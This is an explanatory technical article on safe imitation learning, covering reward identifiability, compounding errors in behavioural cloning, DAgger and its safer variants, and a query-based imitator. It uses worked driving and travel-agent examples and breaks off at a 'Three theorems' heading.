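# Safe imitation learning: learning policies and user preferences from demonstrations with safety guarantees

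## Learning from demonstrations and what a safety guarantee says

Imitation learning trains a system to do a task from records of how a person, or a system people already trust, does it. These records are called demonstrations, and the person or system that produced them is the demonstrator. The learner uses the demonstrations to work out a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Safe imitation learning adds a mathematical bound on how often, or how badly, the trained system can do something the demonstrator would not have done or would not accept.

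A car might learn to drive from a year of one driver's recorded trips. The driver leaves a long gap on the motorway, prefers the river road to the ring road and brakes late. These preferences vary between drivers, and a car that gets them slightly wrong is annoying to ride in. Stopping at red lights is a safety rule that applies to every driver, and saving time never justifies breaking it. The car must follow it even on its first trip through a strange town. The recordings contain both preferences and safety rules but don't label which is which. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, separate the two by assuming that all drivers share the same safety rules, while their routes and driving styles can differ.

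### Decision processes, with and without constraints

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (where the car is, how fast it is going, the colour of the light), a set of actions (brake, accelerate, steer) and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ that scores each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters must be part of the state. Running a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ from the start produces a trajectory, and the policy's discounted return is the average, over trajectories, of the rewards it collects:

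$$G_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now.

A second quantity, the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, records how often the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits discounted in the same way. For finite sets of states and actions the return is then a weighted sum:

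$$G_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

This identity implies that two policies with the same occupancy earn the same return under every reward function. A car that visits the same states and takes the same actions in them as often as the driver does will therefore do as well as the driver under the driver's own reward function, even if nobody knows what it is.

A constrained MDP adds cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and a threshold $\xi_j$ for each. The expected discounted cost $J_j(\pi)$ has the same form as the return, with $c_j$ in place of $r$. The policies with $J_j(\pi)\le \xi_j$ for every $j$ form the safe set, and the aim is to find the policy in that set with the highest return. For the red light, let the cost be 1 whenever the car crosses the line on red and 0 otherwise. Since $J_j$ is an average, a threshold of 0.01 lets the car run a light occasionally. Only a threshold of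 zero rules this out, because costs cannot be negative and so average to zero only if the car runs a light with probability zero.

Adding a large enough penalty to the reward works in a finite process with a threshold of zero, but it can fail when the threshold is above zero. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some constrained processes, every reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour also has unsafe optimal policies. For example, suppose a driver chooses once between a fast road (reward 1, cost 1) and a slow road (reward 0, cost 0), with a threshold of 0.3. The best safe policy takes the fast road 30% of the time. Without constraints, a reward function can make that mixture optimal only if it gives both roads the same reward. Taking the fast road every time is then also optimal, even though its cost of 1 exceeds the threshold.

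### Two routes from demonstrations to behaviour

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, with each recorded pair of state and action as a labelled example. Training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions more probable, typically by maximising $\sum \log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recordings. It needs no reward function, model of traffic or trial driving. However, small errors carry the car into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it makes more errors. Brown (2020) also argues in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that cloning teaches a robot how the demonstrator acts but not why, which can lead to dangerous behaviour in situations the demonstrations never covered. For instance, a cloned policy might learn to stop at a particular junction, when the driver had stopped there because of the traffic light.

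Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer why the demonstrator acts as they do. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), describes the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner then runs reinforcement learning (trial-and-error optimisation of a policy) on the inferred reward. In principle, this lets the car handle a new route, or even drive better than the person it learned from. The classical methods need a lot of computation because they must solve a decision problem again for each candidate reward.

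Driving was an early example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum, $r(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, of known features such as speed or distance to the next car. A policy's return is then $w^\top\Phi(\pi)$, where $\Phi(\pi)$ holds the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals are close to the expert's, its return is too, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm brings the totals close, so the learner performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

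### Why many reward functions fit the same demonstrations

It may never recover the reward because the demonstrations do not determine one. A reward that is the same in every state makes every policy optimal, and, as Martin notes in lecture slides on the subject, $R$ and $5R$ explain the same behaviour. A less obvious case is potential shaping. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state (this $\Phi$ has nothing to do with the feature totals above) and change the reward to

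$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory, shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the returns of all trajectories from the same starting state shift by the same amount, and no choice between them changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that combining shaping with positive scaling of the reward corresponds exactly to multiplying the return by a positive constant and adding another constant.

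*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows how much of the reward remains undetermined. The result assumes that the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and maximizes the return plus a bonus for randomness. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, the policy fixes $n(k-1)$ of them, and $n$ remain free. For 100 states and 4 actions, 100 of the 400 entries remain free however long the demonstrator is recorded. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions, and finds that demonstrations cannot rule out shaping of the reward or any change to it in places the demonstrator's policy never reaches.

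Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, for most kinds of data, the remaining ambiguity about the reward makes no difference if the learned reward is used only to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. But the ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. For rewards that depend on the next state, they prove that a reward can fit the original data perfectly and still take any expected value wherever the transition rule is different. Braking on ice has different consequences from braking on a dry road, so a year of dry-road recordings may put no limit on the reward learned for braking on ice.

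The red light example has a similar problem even when there is no ice. If the learner assumes that the driver acts optimally, it can infer from a perfect record of stopping only that running the light is no better than stopping. A reward that scores running the light slightly below stopping fits the record as well as one that scores it as a catastrophe. If a small bonus for arriving early is added to both, the first reward can lead the learner to run the light while the second still leads it to stop.

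### Two models of how people choose

Real drivers are not optimal, and most methods replace perfect optimality with a formula for how often people choose the worse option. For demonstrations the standard one is Boltzmann rationality. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return the demonstrator can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

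$\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. Suppose a driver at an amber light values braking at 5 and driving on at 4. With $\beta=1$ the driver brakes with probability $e^5/(e^5+e^4)\approx 0.73$, and with $\beta=3$ the probability is about 0.95.

The formula turns frequencies into strengths of preference, but this helps only a little with the red light. Suppose the driver met 1,000 red lights and stopped at all of them. A driver who runs one light in a thousand would produce the same record with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$. With $\beta=1$, and stopping and running as the only options, that rate corresponds to a gap in $Q^*$ of about 6.9. The record is therefore only weak evidence for a gap of 700 over a gap of 7. Ordinary driving provides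 very little information about how bad the driver thinks a rare, terrible act would be.

The other standard model covers pairwise preferences, where a user looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, use the Bradley-Terry model, in which $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along trajectory $\tau$:

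$$P(\tau_j \text{ preferred to } \tau_i)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

If two trips have totals of 6 and 4 and $\beta=1$, the user picks the better one with probability $e^6/(e^6+e^4)\approx 0.88$. The learner uses the formula in reverse, so if a user prefers one trip three times out of four, it infers a gap of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ between the totals. This also takes far less computation than the Boltzmann model, since it only adds up rewards along two recorded trips, while computing $Q^*$ requires solving the whole decision problem.

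Skalse and colleagues show that the user's mistakes help identify the reward. A user who never errs reveals only the order of the trips, while one who errs according to the formula also reveals how much better one trip is than another, because close calls produce more errors. Unlimited comparisons of short fragments, down to single steps, by such a user would determine the reward for everything that can happen. If the user compares only complete trips, the reward can still differ by shaping whose potential is the same at every starting point.

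All of this depends on the errors following the formula, which is a case of a more general assumption called realizability: the truth, whether the demonstrator's actual policy or the actual reward, is among the hypotheses the learner considers. If the driver slows down near schools and no feature in the learner's reward represents schools, more data will make the learner more confident in a wrong answer. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so in practice the assumption is usually false to some degree, and how much damage that does depends on the method.

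### What the guarantees bound

Brown calls an algorithm safe if it provides a measure of confidence in the correctness of its output. Under this definition, a method that correctly reports that its policy might be terrible counts as safe, and somebody still has to decide not to deploy the policy. Other researchers bound the policy's behaviour itself. The table gives a typical form of each guarantee, where $\pi$ is the learned policy, $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound is wrong, not the chance of an accident.

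| What the guarantee bounds | Typical form | Standard of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a bad event $B$ | $P_\pi(B)$ is at most some function of $P_{\text{demonstrator}}(B)$ | The demonstrator's own conduct |
| Lost performance | True performance is at least $\hat g$, with probability $1-\delta$ | The demonstrator's true reward, which nobody observes |
| Constraint violation | $J_j(\pi)\le\xi_j+\epsilon$ for every $j$, with probability $1-\delta$ | Limits that a designer writes down or a learner infers from safe demonstrations |
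| Ranking of unsafe options | Each unsafe option scores below the acceptable ones | Whoever decides which options are unsafe |
| Harm relative to a trusted system $\pi_0$ | $J(\pi)\le J(\pi_0)+\epsilon$ | The system already in use |

These are hard to compare, and a number small enough to be useful in one row can be of little use in another. Suppose a driver runs a red light on one trip in 10,000, and the car's probability of any event is within 0.01 of the driver's. The car could then run a red light on up to 1.01% of trips, about a hundred times the driver's rate. For rare events, a useful bound has to be a multiple of the demonstrator's probability or add only a tiny amount to it.

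A bound on lost performance, of the kind Brown and colleagues compute, reflects the trade-offs the user would make, including bad ones. If a driver thinks a red light matters less than being late, a car that agrees loses nothing by this measure, which doesn't count pedestrians' preferences. Limits on constraint violation don't depend on one user's preferences in this way. But when the learner infers the limits from demonstrations, someone has to vouch that those demonstrations were safe. Lindner and colleagues need that assumption for their safety result, though they don't need the demonstrators to have driven well in other respects.

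A ranking of outcomes is enough to choose the best option when each option's outcome is certain, but not when outcomes depend on chance. Knowing that a collision is worse than a delay is not enough to decide whether a car should accept a 0.1% risk of collision to save ten minutes. Judging a new system against a trusted one avoids the need to define acceptable harm from scratch, which is attractive where a service has run for years and nobody agrees on the limit. But if the old system shows something harmful to one user in fifty, a new system that does the same will pass.

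## How copying errors grow over time and how many demonstrations a bound needs

In behavioural cloning, small errors lead to more errors. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action with probability $e$ in the situations that the expert (the demonstrator) meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that its extra cost over $T$ steps can then reach $T^2e$, which grows with the square of the task's length.

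### Where the square comes from

Let each step have a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. Write $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy, and assume the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $e_i$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step $i$. The error rate $e$ is the average of $e_1,\dots,e_T$.

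Now send the learner and the expert on the same trip with the same traffic. Until they first disagree they are in the same states, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $i$ is at most $e_i$. After that the learner could be anywhere. In the worst case, step $i$ and every later step cost 1 more than they would have, which makes $T-i+1$ steps in all. Adding this up over all the places where the first disagreement could fall gives

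$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,e_i\;\le\;T\sum_{i=1}^{T}e_i\;=\;T^2e$$

For $T=100$ and $e=0.001$, the extra cost is at most 10 out of a possible 100. If each mistake added 1 to the cost on the step where it happened and had no later effect, the extra cost would be $Te=0.1$.

The expected cost reaches the full 10 only if all the errors come at the start of the trip; errors spread evenly over it give 5.05. Suppose the car takes a wrong turn out of the garage on one trip in ten and never finds a familiar road again. That is one wrong action per thousand on the expert's states, so $e=0.001$, and the expected cost is $0.1\times100=10$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) confirms that the bound is tight and cites a second example, due to Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence from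 its own previous output. With the same $T$ and $e$, the paper's formula for that example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. For discounted returns, the lecture slides *Imitation Learning* derive the matching bound $2e/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $T$.

The quadratic bound holds no matter how well the expert would recover from the learner's mistakes. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a bound for cloning, $TCue$, that is smaller when $C$ and $u$ are small. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and $C$ is the largest ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's, for any state at any step. With $C=3$ and $u=2$, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.6. But if the learner can reach a state that the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite and only the quadratic bound, $T^2e$,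 applies.

### Labelling the states the learner visits

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, does not need $C$ because it trains on the learner's own states. In the first round, the expert drives and the learner trains on the recording. In each later round, the newest policy drives, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The learner then retrains on all the labels collected so far. Finally, the algorithm returns the policy that did best on validation runs.

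The proof that this helps has two parts. For the first, imagine trips on which the learner drives the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. Raising $t$ by one changes only who acts at a single step. If the two agree there, nothing changes, and if they disagree, the cost rises by at most $u$. Going from a trip driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the learner takes $T$ such changes, so

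$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+u\,T\,e'$$

where $e'$ is the rate of disagreement on the states that the learner itself visits. With $u=1$ and $e'=0.001$, the extra cost over 100 steps is at most 0.1. This is where DAgger needs recoverability, meaning that $u$ stays small however long the trip is. A driver can correct a slight drift out of lane within seconds. Nobody can correct a drive off a cliff, and there $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings back the square. Mistakes that cannot be undone therefore need other methods.

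The second part of the proof shows that DAgger finds a policy with a small $e'$. In each round, DAgger scores the current policy on the states it visits, before training on them. Retraining on all the data so far is a "no-regret" procedure, which means that over many rounds the average score approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight on the same states. At least one of the policies must do as well as the average. For this step, Ross and colleagues assume that the training loss is bounded and strongly convex, and the cost bound also needs that loss to be at least as large as the rate of disagreement. With unlimited driving in each round, the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. With only a few trips per round, their theorem requires on the order of $u^2T^2\log(1/\delta)$ rounds to hold with probability $1-\delta$.

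The resulting bound is $uTe_N$ plus a constant, where $e_N$ is the loss of the best available policy on all the states visited in training. These states are more varied than the expert's, so $e_N$ can be larger than the $e$ of a cloned policy. In the example, $uTe_N$ is 0.1, so a constant of 1 would be ten times as large, though more rounds of training would shrink the constant.

DAgger did much better than cloning in experiments. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game, using a human player's steering as labels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because they were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. The policy from an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced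 a policy that never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from further back, so the recordings never showed what to do right next to an obstacle.

The kart learned to recover by making mistakes, and when it fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle, which can't be done with a real car. In the version of DAgger that often worked best, the expert drives only in the first round and afterwards just labels the correct actions. In a real car, that expert would be a passenger with no way to take over. DAgger can also let the expert act on a random fraction of steps, but those steps are no more likely to come just before a collision than on an empty road. The guarantee covers the policy that training produces and doesn't limit what earlier policies do during training.

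### Handing control back during training

SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger aim to make this stage safer by choosing when the expert is in control. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes both as related work. In SafeDAgger (Zhang and Cho, 2017), a second model predicts the learner's error, and the learner asks for help whenever the predicted error passes a threshold. EnsembleDAgger (Menda and colleagues, 2019) trains several copies of the learner and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The expert takes over when the copies disagree too much or when the learner's action is too far from the expert's. The second check takes far more of the expert's time because it requires knowing what the expert would do even when the learner is in control.

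Cohen and colleagues report that these methods needed few labels for the losses they incurred, and that EnsembleDAgger produced a more robust learner. These findings all come from experiments in environments that restart after a failure, and they don't bound the chance of a crash during training. SafeDAgger's error predictor is a learned model, so it can fail in the same unfamiliar places as the policy it monitors. Five copies of a policy trained on dry-road recordings may agree with one another and still all brake too late on ice. An alarm that catches 99% of dangerous moments will miss about ten if training contains a thousand of them. Even a correct alarm doesn't help if it comes too late for the expert to prevent a crash.

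A stricter rule would end each run at the first wrong action, but then nobody learns what would have come next. *Learning from First Discrepancies with Joint Reset and Pilot Guarantees* (Certik, 2026) calculates how many runs this rule needs for yes-or-no decisions. If one of the available rules makes no mistakes, the number grows as $(d+1)D$ divided by the tolerated failure rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $D$ is the most decisions a run can contain and $d$ measures how flexible the set of rules is. With $d=10$, $D=100$ and a tolerated rate of 1%, this expression gives 110,000 runs. The theorem assumes that the learner's choices do not affect which decisions come up, so it suits an inspector working down a list better than a self-driving car.

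### When cloning does not depend on the horizon

Some problems may not need this interaction. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the log-probability objective from the previous section. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) write in their summary of that work, in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, that the length of the task may not harm performance when this loss is used.

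A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies that includes the expert's. Take a policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere on a fraction $p$ of whole trips. The chance that it matches every action in $n$ independent recorded trips is $(1-p)^n$, which is less than $\exp(-pn)$. Allowing for all the policies in $\Pi$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy that fits the recordings perfectly has

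$$p\le\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

On all other trips the learner does exactly what the expert would have done. If the total reward for a trip lies between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most $Rp$, a bound that does not include $T$. With a million candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, about 1,700 recorded trips are enough for $p\le0.01$.

The quadratic bound still holds. In the garage example, $p$ is 0.1 and $e$ is $p/T$, so $T^2e$ and $Tp$ are both 10. One factor of $T$ came from measuring mistakes per action instead of per trip. The other remains if costs add up at every step, since $R$ is then as large as $T$, but disappears if the trip has a single score, such as arriving or not arriving. Task length can also matter through $\Pi$. If the policy uses a separate rule for each step, the number of possible combinations of rules grows exponentially with $T$, so its logarithm grows in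 proportion to $T$.

The argument relies on realizability, which means that the expert's policy is in $\Pi$. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) likewise interpret Foster, Block and Misra's result as showing that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive learning disappears when the learner can represent the expert accurately.

### Continuous actions

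It also relies on the learner matching the expert's action exactly. This is reasonable for a choice between braking and not braking, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. A learner that is always off by a thousandth of a degree differs from the expert at every step, so $e=1$ and a bound of $T^2e$ rules nothing out. Simchowitz and colleagues study learners that can only approximate the expert's action, and find that errors can grow exponentially.

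Suppose a car is stable without steering, so that its distance from the centre of its lane halves at every step, and the expert doesn't steer. The learned policy steers the car away from the centre by 0.6 times its current distance. When the car is one millimetre from the centre, this error is only 0.6 millimetres, which is hard to notice in recordings where the car never strays. But the error makes the car unstable, because its distance is now multiplied by $0.5+0.6=1.1$ at each step, and one millimetre grows to almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

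A more careful learner would avoid this particular mistake, but the theorem shows that in some problems no learner in a broad class can avoid mistakes like it. The proof uses two possible pairs of car and driver, which the learner has too little data to tell apart. Each driver's habits keep their own car steady but would destabilise the other car. Not steering would be safe in both cars, but it would imitate neither driver well. Any policy that imitates well on the recorded states destabilises one of the two cars.

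The assumptions mostly favour the learner. The expert and the system are smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away exponentially both when the system runs alone and when the expert controls it. The learner sees only the expert's trajectories and does not know how the system responds to its actions. Its policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness must be the same in every state. For some families of such problems, the error in operation is at least $\exp(\Omega(T))$ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, so the ratio grows exponentially with the task length $T$. The result covers inverse reinforcement learning as well as cloning if the learner gets no further interaction. If the system can be unstable, exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that only watches the expert.

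In a simulation of one of these hard systems, ordinary cloning accumulated large errors. Sending no control signal did worse at first but ended up better than every learned policy. Policies that broke one of the theorem's restrictions also improved on ordinary cloning. Diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary from state to state, did better, and committing to blocks of four or eight actions helped further.

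Better recordings can also help. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids the problem if the expert is smooth and keeps the system stable, and if the recorded trajectories are spread out enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gets this spread by mixing ordinary demonstrations with ones in which noise disturbs the expert's controls. This requires an expert who is willing to operate the system under those disturbances. The paper's bound on the total trajectory error grows only linearly with $T$.

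Rounding actions to a fixed list of values makes exact agreement with the demonstrator possible again, but every rounded action is slightly wrong. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that the effect of these errors depends on how stable the system is, and that the bound can become arbitrarily poor when the system is only weakly stable.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

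A human driver can follow a police officer's hand signals at a junction. A car whose cameras can't make out the gestures will sometimes do the wrong thing however many recordings it has. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study learners like this, for whom realizability fails. They bound the loss of one method, STILE, which compares every candidate policy with the demonstrations, by

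$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_E}\rVert_1+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that policy $\pi$ produces, and $N$ is the number of expert samples. The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the first doesn't because it measures how far the expert is from the closest policy the learner can choose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a distance of 0.02, the first term equals 6 on a scale where the best possible return is 100. The theorem assumes a finite set of policies and known transition probabilities, and comparing all the policies is too slow for most practical uses.

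The paper's faster method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that starts practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations. It avoids quadratic growth in error if the learner's policies satisfy a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. Roughly, this means that improvements available within the learner's own set of policies must come close to the best improvements possible at the expert's states, whichever reward in the assumed class is the true one. Starting from the expert's states can still waste effort. A humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never manage to get that far. The paper therefore proposes also starting runs from states that policies within the learner's abilities can reach, and its experiments support this. The method doesn't need an expert to answer questions, but it does need somewhere to practise, and the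 paper gives safety as a reason to keep that practice short.

Viano and colleagues find that querying the expert also helps when the expert's policy is hard to represent but the value of its actions is not. For example, a driver might choose between two equally good roads by some complicated habit. A learner must reproduce the habit to copy the driver's policy, but it only has to know that the roads are equally good to match the driver's return. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, assumes that the learner's set of value functions includes the expert's, which gives the expected return from taking an action and then continuing as the expert would. OVI learns the time steps in order, training each one on states reached through its own earlier choices and querying the expert in those states.

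For finite sets of actions and value functions, they prove that OVI comes within $\eta$ of the expert's return after a number of queries of order

$$\frac{T^5Q_{\max}^4\log A\,\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\eta^4}$$

up to further logarithmic factors. $A$ is the number of actions, $|\mathcal Q|$ the number of value functions and $Q_{\max}$ the largest possible total reward. For $T=100$, $Q_{\max}=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the factors $T^5/\eta^4$ alone come to $10^{14}$, so the theorem is no guide to how much data to collect. In their simulations, ten rounds of queries were enough for OVI to beat both cloning and DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

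They also prove that the queries are necessary. If the only assumption is that the learner's value functions include the expert's, any method that learns from recordings alone needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's possible policies. For an important class of value-based methods, even unlimited recordings can be insufficient.

### Why a small average can hide a disaster

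All of these results bound an average, which does not show where the errors fall. Suppose one action in a thousand comes at a red light. A policy that runs every red light but agrees with the driver everywhere else has $e=0.001$, the rate used at the start of this section. DAgger's bound does not rule out this policy. If the driver can carry on safely after each violation, $u$ is small and the bound on the extra cost is about 0.1 per trip of 100 steps. If running a light has a cost of 1, this figure is accurate and corresponds to about one violation every ten trips.

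Matching the expert's return gives little protection against a disaster that the reward barely penalizes. Making the disaster the only cost gives a bound on its probability. If a crash costs 1 and can happen at most once per trip, the learner's probability of crashing exceeds the expert's by at most $uTe'$. To keep this excess below one in a million with $T=100$ and $u=1$, $e'$ must be below $10^{-8}$. Checking that on a fixed policy with 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent test actions without a single disagreement. If the only available bound is $T^2e$, the number rises to 30 billion.

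## An imitator that asks when its models of the demonstrator disagree

An imitator with a small average error can still cause a rare disaster, so Cohen and colleagues bound the probability of each event separately in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They compare what happens when the demonstrator acts the whole time with what happens when an imitator takes over, and prove that events the demonstrator would almost never cause stay unlikely under the imitator.

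Their proof doesn't need an environment that restarts after a failure, whereas DAgger and its variants do. They give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could cover everything that clients might want, so the imitator has to learn while dealing with real clients. At each step it either picks an action or queries the demonstrator, who then picks the action.

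### Choosing an action or asking

The imitator starts with a list of models, each a complete hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves. A model $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after any history $h$ of actions and observations, however long. The list can be infinite as long as its members can be numbered. Each model has a prior weight $w(\pi)$, the weights sum to 1, and the imitator updates them by Bayes' rule:

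$$w(\pi\mid h_{<t})\;\propto\;w(\pi)\prod_{k<t,\ k\text{ queried}}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})$$

Only the demonstrator's own choices enter the product, because the imitator's choices are not evidence about the demonstrator.

The imitator then ranks the models by weight and keeps a "top set". A model stays in if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Suppose three models of a driver have weights 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and $\alpha=0.1$. The second model stays because $0.25/0.95\approx0.26$ is above $\alpha$, and the third drops out because $0.05/1=0.05$ is below it. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models, though never more than $1/\alpha$.

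For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it:

$$m(a)=\min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{top set}}\pi(a\mid h_{<t}),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a m(a)$$

The imitator picks action $a$ with probability $m(a)$ and queries with the leftover probability $\theta$. Suppose that at an amber light one of the two remaining models assigns braking a probability of 0.9 and the other assigns it 0.6. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, drives on with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.3. Only disagreement between the models leads to a query. If both models predicted that the driver would brake at random half the time, the imitator would do the same and never query.

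If the 0.9 model is true, the car drives on with total probability $0.1+0.3\times0.1=0.13$, while the driver would do so with probability 0.1. In general, when the top set contains the true model, $m(a)$ cannot exceed the demonstrator's probability of $a$, so the total probability of any action is at most $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator never takes an action, the imitator therefore never takes it either. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models by weight, so it would sometimes take that action if any model with positive weight gave it positive probability.

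### Three fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who has three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the agent tells the colleagues who find one whether it should have each of four features: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. Each client wants each feature with a hidden probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the agent intuitively answers yes at random with that probability. Three clients and four features give 12 unknown probabilities, so there are $3^{12}=531{,}441$ possible models. At each step, client 1 makes a request with probability 1/4, and clients 2 and 3 with probability 1/16 each. Otherwise the agent does nothing, as all the models predict.

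A client quits if some other set of tastes would explain the restaurants more than 100 times as well as the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one restaurant without a star.

With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps. About 12,300 steps per run would have involved a request, so the agent handled roughly 4% of the requests. No client quit in any run, but at 95% confidence this is still compatible with a chance of up to 14% per run of losing a client.

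If all the models start with equal weight, they are all in the top set at first. For every feature, some model always predicts "yes", so any answer containing a "no" has a minimum probability of zero across the models. Every model assigns four yeses a probability of at least $(1/3)^4=1/81$. The imitator therefore queries the demonstrator on the first request with probability 80/81.

The paper reports the weights at step 1000 of one run. Client 2 wants vegetarian options with probability 2/3, local specialities with probability 1/3, and a star and an Instagrammable setting every time. The weights imply that the agent had answered 44 of this client's requests by then and had asked for local specialities in 11 of them. Each request without local specialities doubles the odds of 1/3 against 2/3, and each request with them halves those odds, so the 44 requests make 1/3 more likely than 2/3 by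 a factor of $2^{22}$, or about 4 million. The value 2/3 still stays in the top set, because $\alpha$ is about $2^{-46.5}$.

The agent gives the answer "no vegetarian options, star, no local specialities, Instagrammable" with probability $\tfrac13\times1\times\tfrac23\times1=\tfrac29$. A model with 2/3 for local specialities assigns it only $\tfrac13\times1\times\tfrac13\times1=\tfrac19$. This is the lowest probability from any model in the top set, so the imitator picks the answer itself with probability 1/9. A model that also had 2/3 for the star would assign it 2/27, but that model's weight is about $2^{-48}$, just too low for the top set.

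The same calculation for client 2's other possible answers gives the following probabilities.

| Vegetarian options | Local specialities | Agent | Imitator, without asking | Imitator, including queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.251 |
| no | yes | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.144 |
| yes | no | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.391 |
| yes | yes | 0.222 | 0.074 | 0.214 |

All four answers include a star and an Instagrammable setting. The agent and the imitator both give the other twelve possible answers probability zero. The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.37, so it would query the agent about this client's next request with probability 0.63. The probabilities in the last column are already close to the agent's.

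### Three theorems

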